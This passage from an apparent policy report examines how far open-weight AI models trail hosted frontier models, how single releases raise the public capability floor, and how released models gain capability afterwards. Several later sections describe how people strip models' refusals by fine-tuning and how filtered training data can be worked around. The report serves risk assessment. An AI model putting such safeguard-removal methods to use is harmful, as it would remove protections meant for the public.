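For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the longest estimate of the lag is nearly four times the shortest. Contamination and the choice of tasks probably explain most of this difference. The significance rule and the difference between release-day and daily lags explain some of the spread between studies, but not the spread within AISI's own results.

Hosting can also make the lag look too long, especially on private benchmarks. Researchers with private questions often avoid the Chinese developers' own services, which might keep the data, and use other hosting companies instead. A small mistake in how such a company runs the model can lower the model's scores without anyone noticing. But this can't explain the six-month lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on servers it had set up itself and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check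 for errors.

All these figures are backward-looking, because they measure the age of the hosted model that an open-weight model has matched. Policymakers usually want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier, which nobody can observe yet. For the frontier of September 2024, the wait was the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, but nobody knew that until January 2025. Averaging the completed waits doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out hosted models that are still unmatched, whose waits may turn out to be the longest.

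The frontier in these comparisons also includes only public models. Epoch points out that developers don't always release their best models, and in November 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Every lag would be longer if it were measured from the day a capability first existed inside a company.

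The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The report estimates that open-weight models lag hosted models by 4.4 months, and that the task length for hosted models doubles every 5.5 months. Hosted models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would raise that ratio to 2.8.

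Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI finds that it is shrinking on cyber tasks. yaroslavvb finds that it fell from nearly 10 months at DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch's averages rose slightly, and the benchmark-by-benchmark timings suggest that the lag was smallest around R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. yaroslavvb's estimate was near its highest within a month of that low.

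Benchmarks work best for comparing models from the period they were designed for. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* calls it a mistake to measure all past models on one fixed set, because people design benchmarks to separate current models and developers then improve on them until all score near the top. An index built from the hard tasks of 2026 would barely distinguish between the weak models of 2023. The mix of tasks also affects the measured trend. Doubleword found an almost flat average lag of just under five months, with rapid gains in coding offsetting slow losses elsewhere, so a coding-heavy index would show open-weight models catching up and a broader one might not.

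### The position in December 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models independently, is the most quoted ranking, but it is easy to misread. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro joint first among open-weight models in April 2026 with 54, six points behind GPT-5.5. In June, GLM-5.2 led with 51. The top score was lower because the company had moved to a new version of the index with harder tests, which also lowered hosted models' scores, and not because the floor had dropped.

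GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 4 September, scored 48.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Interconnects. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the rebuilt index in November, so its score can't be compared with any of the earlier ones.

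For comparisons over time, Raschka uses a separate scale from the same company, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1. On 3 December 2026 it gave these scores, according to Raschka:

| Model | Weights | Score | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | hosted | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | public since 4 November | 337 | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | public since 1 December | 323 | 177 days |

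On this general measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro sets the floor at the level Claude Fable 5.1 reached in early September. Doubleword's post, which has the same date in its title, had predicted that an open-weight model would be at the frontier by then. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, did not change the floor. The PYMNTS headline about matching the frontier refers to finance, where Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a research benchmark. This is an example of open-weight capability being more advanced in one domain than in others.

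The cyber floor has had less recent measurement. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, those models gained full control over the program in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. UK AISI and CAISI had only that benchmark to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability, so their estimate is very uncertain.

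Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more impressed by Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, that hosted models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and that Kimi K3 has now reached the same threshold. Both findings can be true, because Kimi K3 matched hosted models from a few months earlier, but in April two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI measured its gap of 4 to 7 months against models from before those jumps, and cautions that it does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them.

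## How far a single release raises the floor

The public capability floor rose by 42 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between February 2023 and April 2026, in 19 mostly small steps. The biggest, DeepSeek's R1, equaled about six months of average progress. But a release's contribution also depends on how soon another company would have published an equally good model. If that would have happened the next day, holding the first model back would have changed very little.

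### Which releases set records

Epoch AI scores about 80 models with downloadable weights in its May 2026 data. Twenty of them, counting the first, had the highest score of any open-weight model when they came out.

| Release | Date | ECI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | 24 Feb 2023 | 109.32 | – |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | 18 Jul 2023 | 113.14 | 3.82 |
| Stable Beluga 2 (Stability AI) | 20 Jul 2023 | 116.35 | 3.21 |
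| Yi-34B (01.AI) | 2 Nov 2023 | 117.40 | 1.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 11 Dec 2023 | 117.71 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | 17 Apr 2024 | 121.21 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | 18 Apr 2024 | 122.65 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.41 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 7 Jun 2024 | 125.71 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 23 Jul 2024 | 129.05 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.40 | 0.35 |
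| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 12 Dec 2024 | 131.15 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 133.13 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.86 | 6.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | 2.33 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.81 | 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 Apr 2026 | 149.94 | 1.72 |
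| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.60 | 1.66 |

The table dates LLaMA-65B from Meta's restricted release, about a week before the leak. Epoch leaves the public access column blank for GLM-5.1. If Z.ai had not published the weights by the listed date, that row drops out and the rise for Kimi K2.6 becomes 3.38 points.

Epoch's data end in late May 2026. The floor has risen since then, most recently with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the Artificial Analysis scores that show this don't convert into ECI points.

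Chinese companies set all eight records after Phi-4. Meta set four of the first ten records and none afterwards. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scores 133.13, which is 6.7 points below R1 and the same as DeepSeek-V3, a model more than three months older. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.79. That would have been a record in early May, but it was five points below Qwen3-235B Thinking, which Alibaba had published eleven days earlier.

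A model's size is no better a guide to its score than its fame. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023 with 180 billion weights, scored five points lower than Stable Beluga 2, which has 70 billion. Microsoft's Phi-4 has only 14 billion weights but scored two points higher than Llama 3.1-405B.

The table omits some strong models because Epoch had too few benchmark results to score them. These include DeepSeek V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a December 2025 model that outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Either might have set a record, in which case part of the rise shown for a later model should be attributed to the omitted one.

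### How much of a rise is noise

Epoch publishes an uncertainty range with each score, and the ranges are wide enough that each record-setting model's range overlaps its predecessor's. Kimi K2.6's range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and Kimi K2.5's from 145.1 to 154.6. The overlap is smallest for R1, whose range starts at 137.4, while DeepSeek-V3's ends at 137.9.

Comparing ranges in this way exaggerates the doubt, because some errors push all the scores in the same direction and leave the differences between models alone. Revisions offer another check. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Epoch AI re-estimated its scores with more benchmark results. Both editions put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scale itself stayed put while other models moved around on it:

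| Model | October 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 128.05 | 129.05 | +1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.34 | 133.13 | +0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.52 | 133.13 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 135.50 | 139.73 | +4.23 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.84 | 140.60 | +5.76 |

A change of method may explain part of this, since the October edition scored each setting of a model separately. But the older models' scores changed by a point or less, while two of the newer models' scores changed by more than four. A rise of under two points is therefore weak evidence that a new model is better than the previous record-holder, and 12 of the 19 rises are that small.

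None of the last four records clearly beats the one before it, but together they raised the floor by 5.8 points in nine months, a gain that is hard to attribute to chance. The data can't establish which of the three companies behind these records is responsible for the gain.

### Jump, duration and area

Three numbers describe what a release did to the floor, and they can point in quite different directions.

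- The jump is the model's capability minus the floor on the day before its release.
- The duration is the time until another release reaches the same capability.
- The area combines them. It adds up, day by day, the difference between the actual floor and the floor as it would have been without this model.

In symbols, if F(t) is the floor on day t and F₋ₘ(t) is the floor recalculated with model m left out, then

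A(m) = sum over all days t of [F(t) − F₋ₘ(t)].

The area is in point-days (one ECI point for one day). If no other model narrows the gap before it closes, the area is the jump times the duration. Usually other models close part of the gap earlier, which makes the area smaller.

These are the results for six of the records, and for gpt-oss-120b, calculated from Epoch's May 2026 scores:

| Release | Jump | Duration | Area (point-days) |
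|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.50 | 1 day | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.34 | 58 days | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.73 | 128 days | 524 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.33 | 58 days | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.62 | 129 days | 268 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.76 | 70 days | 70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | none | – | 0 |

Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen3-235B Thinking made almost the same jump, but the area for Qwen3 is more than 70 times as large. Mixtral's area is so small because Meta released Llama 3 one day later. Similarly, Mistral released Mistral Large 2 one day after Llama 3.1-405B came out, and Mistral Large 2 alone would have closed more than half of the gap.

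The jump matters for defenders, because a sudden one catches them unprepared. The duration matters for deciding whether to hold a model back, because it is roughly how much delay that would achieve. For Mixtral 8x22B, the duration was one day. The area is useful for comparing the overall effect of different releases, such as a large jump that others soon matched and a small one that lasted.

All three remove only one model at a time, so they miss the combined effect of several releases. If two companies publish equally capable models on the same day, removing either one leaves the floor unchanged. Each model therefore gets an area of zero, even though the floor would be lower if neither had been published. The same happens when several companies publish at short intervals. Each can truthfully claim that its own release made little difference, while the floor rises by 13 points a year. The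 total effect of an industry that publishes weights is much larger than the sum of these areas.

Every point also counts equally toward the area, but there is no reason to think that a point at 110 matters as much for public safety as one at 150. A model with an area of zero can still raise the floor in one domain, or for people whose hardware can't run the record-holder.

### DeepSeek-R1

R1 has the largest jump and area of the releases above, and it shows where the calculation is useful and where it fails.

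In December 2024, open-weight models were far behind closed models in reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 142.83 on the ECI, while DeepSeek-V3 set the floor at 133.13. In an older comparison by Epoch AI, o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and by 29 on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH. DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 cut the ECI gap from 9.7 points to 3.0.

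To find the area, take R1 out of the record and see what would have set the floor instead.

1. From 20 January to 24 March, the best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3 at 133.13. The gap is 6.73 points for 63 days, or 424 point-days.
2. On 24 March, DeepSeek published an updated V3 that scores 137.19. The gap is 2.67 points for 36 days, or 96 point-days.
3. On 29 April, Alibaba published Qwen3-235B, which scores 139.73. The gap is 0.13 points for 29 days, or 4 point-days.
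4. On 28 May, DeepSeek's update of R1 overtook the original, and the gap closed completely.

The total is 524 point-days, and four-fifths of it comes from the first nine weeks. By the end of April, the difference between Qwen3-235B and R1 was far too small to measure, so R1 in effect made its level of capability publicly available about 14 weeks early.

That conclusion depends on Epoch's latest scores. In the October 2025 edition, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored below the updated V3, so by those scores its April release would have closed none of the gap.

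A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes every later model would have appeared on the same day, with the same abilities, if R1 had never come out. This is certainly false for the May 2025 update, which is a new version of R1. It is doubtful for others. DeepSeek described R1's training methods in a paper, and on the day of the release it also published smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, that it had trained on R1's outputs. Rival developers could learn from all of this. If some of the later models owed their existence or their quality to R1, the floor without R1 would have stayed low for longer. The area grows quickly as the assumption changes:

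| Later releases that depended on R1 | Area (point-days) |
|---|---|
| None | 524 |
| The May 2025 update of R1 | 655 |
| Also the March 2025 update of V3 | 801 |
| Also Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | about 1,290 |

Even the last figure stops in July 2025, when Qwen3-235B Thinking passed the updated R1. If that model also depended on R1, the area keeps growing after that date, with no obvious end.

The number may be smaller. Alibaba published a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in November 2024, two months before R1, and released the full version on 5 March 2025. Epoch has no ECI score for either version, but if the full one was as good as R1, the gap closed 44 days after R1's release and the area is only about 300 point-days. The preview also suggests that open-weight reasoning models would have appeared without R1, though perhaps not such good ones.

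The estimate for R1 ranges from about 300 to about 1,300 point-days, depending on assumptions that nobody can test directly. The 6.7-point jump is much more reliable because it compares R1 only with models that already existed.

Llama 2 shows the same flaw even more clearly. Two days after Meta published it, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 that scored 3.2 points higher, so the simple calculation gives Llama 2 an area of 8 point-days. With both models removed, the area is about 600 point-days, slightly more than the simple calculation gives for R1. An accurate count therefore has to at least remove a model's derivatives along with the model itself.

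### OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss

These calculations all rely on hindsight. A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to estimate the jump beforehand, and for specific dangers, because a general index doesn't show whether a model helps with weapons. The best-documented attempt is OpenAI's, for gpt-oss-120b.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates describe only the released version, which anyone with the weights can retrain. To estimate the worst case, they trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish the altered models.

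The researchers imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They also used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025.

They then made two comparisons. One was with an absolute standard, the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. The team used a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests as a reference point, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

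The other comparison was with models the public already had: DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It in effect measured the jump in capability in a single domain. To estimate what web access adds to an open-weight model, the researchers also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1.

The biology tests covered practical know-how, mistakes in laboratory protocols, failed experiments and open-ended questions about biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The altered gpt-oss did as follows:

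| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | worse | slightly better than R1 (May 2025) |
| Gryphon Free Response | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | worse | clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | similar | 3 to 5 points better than R1 (May 2025) with web access |

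Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then published the weights.

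The release of gpt-oss-120b did not raise the floor on the general index, but on these tests it probably raised it a little in biology, a domain people worry about.

On Gryphon Free Response, which contains the open-ended questions about threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human experts. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed this capability. The retrained model still fell short of experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, although the team had trained it specifically for that.

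OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's biological knowledge by roughly halving the data from several biology-related sources in its original training. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so the reduction had no visible effect. Researchers also used more computing power at the time of answering, by having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer, but this brought no improvement on the two tests where they tried it.

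The evidence on cybersecurity is thinner. The altered model did worse on hacking puzzles and simulated networks than o3, which was well below High, and there was no human baseline. In the model card, OpenAI addresses only biology when considering whether gpt-oss would advance what open-weight models could do, so its overall conclusion about cybersecurity rests mainly on the absolute standard.

### How far to trust the estimate

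The study has several weaknesses, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The team retrained only gpt-oss, not the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models, and acknowledges that this underestimates what those models could do at their worst. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss raised the floor. If the team had put equal effort into Kimi K2, for example, the small advantage in biology might have disappeared.

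Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside tests compare gpt-oss with only one of the three open-weight rivals. Because new models can change the baseline this quickly, an estimate of how far a release raises the floor can be out of date before the release it is meant to inform.

Other weaknesses make the result look more reassuring than it should. o3 was a sensible marker for the High level, but it was no longer the most capable hosted system in biology, as OpenAI had by then decided to treat its newer ChatGPT Agent as High. Matching o3 therefore meant being below the High threshold, but it did not measure distance from the frontier. Most of the biology tests are also harmless stand-ins made up of written questions. They measure a model's knowledge and its ability to solve problems on paper, and nobody in the study observed a novice attempting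 laboratory work with the model's help.

The search for the worst case was limited by the skill of the people who ran it. If a skilled team tries and fails to push a model past a threshold, that is better evidence of difficulty than a refusal test provides. But someone may later invent a method that works, and the weights will still be available then. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila in Montreal, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

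OpenAI was also evaluating its own product ahead of a planned launch. Nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment exactly, because OpenAI has, for good reason, kept the altered weights and detailed training recipe private. SecureBio's involvement helps, but it covered the biology tests and not the retraining. However, OpenAI did publish the mildly unfavourable result that the release might add some capability in biology, when it could have reported only that the model was below High.

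Finally, the study estimates the size of the improvement but not how long it would take another model to match it. If gpt-oss gave the public slightly better help with failed experiments than any earlier open-weight model, how much that matters depends partly on whether the next model to match it was a week or a year away. OpenAI could not have known in August 2025 how long that would take, but it could have made a forecast. New records on the ECI had been arriving about every two months.

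## What a released model can become after its release

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b measured what one skilled team could get out of the model in August 2025. The weights haven't changed since, but people keep finding better ways to use such models, so a released model's capability depends on the date as well as on its weights. Let c(m, t) be the most that anyone can get out of model m at date t, using methods known by then and no new large-scale training. This number never falls, because published methods are as hard to withdraw as published weights. A release-day score reflects only the methods that testers had tried by then, so, measurement error aside, it is a lower bound on what the model adds to the capability floor.

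People improve a released model by fine-tuning it, training it to reason at length before it answers, giving it better tools and software, or using more computation on each task. They can also remove its refusals.

### An early estimate of the gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects other researchers' published techniques for improving trained models and expresses their benefits in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the estimated training compute that a similar model would need to perform equally well without it.

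Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests, learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost |
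|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Agent software that plans and retries | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

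"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These numbers are rough. Davidson's team ran no experiments of its own and left out the cost of skilled labour. The gains are also narrower than those from five times the training compute, which helps with nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to extrapolate from this work, lists further problems, including an ill-defined "average task" and too little data on how well the techniques combine. Without that data, a gain of 20 from tools cannot simply be multiplied by a gain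 of 9 from step-by-step reasoning.

The techniques in the table are also old. Developers now routinely train models to reason and use tools before publishing them, so a model released in 2026 already has much of this benefit. The 2023 figures are better evidence that people discover cheap and valuable techniques after a model's training ends than of how much a current model can still improve.

### Training the same weights further

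More recent evidence comes from comparing published models with later versions of them. Stability AI fine-tuned Llama 2-70B into Stable Beluga 2, which scored 3.2 ECI points higher. That gain equals about three months of the floor's average progress.

Reasoning training has produced larger gains. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of its V3 model, and the score rose by 6.7 points. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and that R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 including V3's training, so the extra training used about 6% as many operations as the original. At the chip speeds and prices that Sastry and colleagues assumed, this extra training would cost about $1 million, give or take $500,000 because the estimates are rounded. That figure excludes failed experiments and salaries.

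The table gives the same comparison for other models, using Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates.

| Published model | Later version | Days later | ECI gain | Total training compute (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | Stable Beluga 2 | 2 | 3.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 6.7 | 3.3 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87 | 6.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
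| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 117 | 5.0 | 3.0 → 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 340 | 13.3 | 3.3 → 4.2 |

Much of the ability that reasoning training brings out may already be in a model's weights. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. It selected 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before this training and right after it, then gave the original model 64 attempts at each. About 24% of single attempts succeeded, and the original model solved every problem at least once. On these problems, the training made an existing ability reliable. Longer training added a modest amount of new reasoning ability. The problems were easy and the model was small, so the proportions could differ for a large model.

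A developer can't easily predict which problems a model will get better at with further training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares 18 training runs that different groups carried out on two small models. Among problems the models rarely solved, signals such as how often a model already succeeded or how probable it rated a correct solution captured only a minority of the predictable variation in improvement. The results of other groups' runs predicted improvement better, because independent runs tended to improve the same problems. For an open-weight model, most of those runs happen after release. But the finding supports the approach OpenAI took with gpt-oss, since a developer's own attempt to improve a model through further training should reveal some of what outsiders will achieve later.

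Further training sometimes makes a model worse. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, reasoning versions usually beat the ordinary versions of the same models, but the reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral models did worse on almost every dataset. Such failures don't lower the capability floor, because anyone can go back to the original file.

Missing skills are much harder to add. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had seen only error-free mathematical solutions during its original training and so had never learned to correct mistakes. Later fine-tuning failed to teach it this skill, and updating all the weights helped only when the fine-tuning lasted about as long as the original training. Fine-tuning with little compute therefore can't by itself turn a weak model into a strong one, and the best starting point for further training is usually a model already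 near the floor.

### Better software and more attempts

A released model can also do more without any change to its weights. Interconnects notes that the ECI and CAISI's evaluations both use simple, standard set-ups. For coding tasks, the model gets a command line, a basic loop and a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which the tests leave out. Users with that software may get more from an open-weight model than its score suggests. The same is true of hosted models, so this is little evidence about the lag, but the floor is probably higher in absolute terms than the published number.

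Users can also raise a released model's chance of solving a task by running it repeatedly. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, 64 attempts bring that chance to 96%. The user still has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to make a program crash but hard when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory. Repeated answering did not improve gpt-oss's results in OpenAI's biology tests.

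The extra inference is expensive for a company serving millions of users, but one person with one task can afford it. Davidson and colleagues note that even when a technique makes each answer 100 times more expensive, a single user pays a tiny amount compared with the cost of training the model.

### Refusals don't lower the floor

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, after it has already acquired the relevant knowledge. This training leaves most of that knowledge in place. The floor therefore has to include what a model can do once someone removes its refusals, which OpenAI measured for gpt-oss.

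Removing a model's refusals now takes little money or skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report from May 2026, describes how Financial Times journalists did it without specialist hardware. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one common way, up from about 600 in 2024. The maker of one tool told the Financial Times that models altered with it had been downloaded 13 million times. That is his own figure, and as with other download counts, the number of people must be much smaller.

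Tse and colleagues observe that a single altered copy can reach many users, who don't need the skill it took to alter it. They add that ordinary fine-tuning, done with no bad intent, can also weaken safeguards. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may reduce its refusals without noticing. The largest models are a partial exception, since few people have the hardware to alter or run them.

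These counts show that a defender shouldn't rely on a published model's refusals, but they don't measure harm. Some people use altered models for legitimate purposes such as security research, and WXXI News describes the evidence of criminal and extremist use as anecdotal.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. They tried instead to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

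### Knowledge the model never learned

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text, and for the others they filtered out text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document with at least two terms from a list of keywords. The strictest filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main part of the training. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

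The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and, in a second version, had the model rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

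The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology.

This attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run such an attack can run a longer one at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, because the text collection and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that an attacker may need to train for about as long as the developer did, but its example was a missing skill, not missing facts.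 Nobody has shown how much training between these two extremes would overcome the filtering.

Filtering probably has to be nearly complete to work, because half of the documents on a subject will still contain most of the important facts. OpenAI halved the data from several biology sources for gpt-oss and saw no visible effect on the model, but this is weak evidence against more thorough filtering. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to remove too much rather than too little.

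The main weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information themselves. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered questions about it well. An added safeguard made this harder, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring for a long project that draws on hundreds of papers, where much of a model's value lies in finding and combining them. The test provides little evidence about such projects because the passage already contained the answer.

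The results also come from small models that had no chat training and were less capable than other open-weight models of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. A model that large might be better at inferring missing facts from permitted ones, but nobody has published a comparable test on one.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering does not work for everything. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

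They don't discuss cyberattack, but their distinction suggests that it would be a poor candidate for data filtering. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is in a limited number of specialised papers, and most users will never miss it. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes the ability to read code and notice mistakes. Models learn this skill from the enormous quantity of ordinary code in their training data, and paying customers want it. A developer could filter out hacking manuals and descriptions of known flaws, but a good programming model could make up for much of the loss. An attacker could also restore hacking skills more easily through reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system succeeded, while laboratory work has no equally easy check.

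Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, raised a different doubt in the Financial Times report. He warned that a model trained without dangerous material might lack the information needed to recognise malicious use. This could be a real problem for a hosted model. It matters less for an open-weight model, because a malicious user can remove its refusals, and recognising bad intent then no longer protects anyone.

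Filtering limits only what a new release adds. The biology floor depends on the model with the most biological capability, so one unfiltered model of similar general ability cancels the benefit of filtering all the others.

### Whether the next release makes these gains irrelevant

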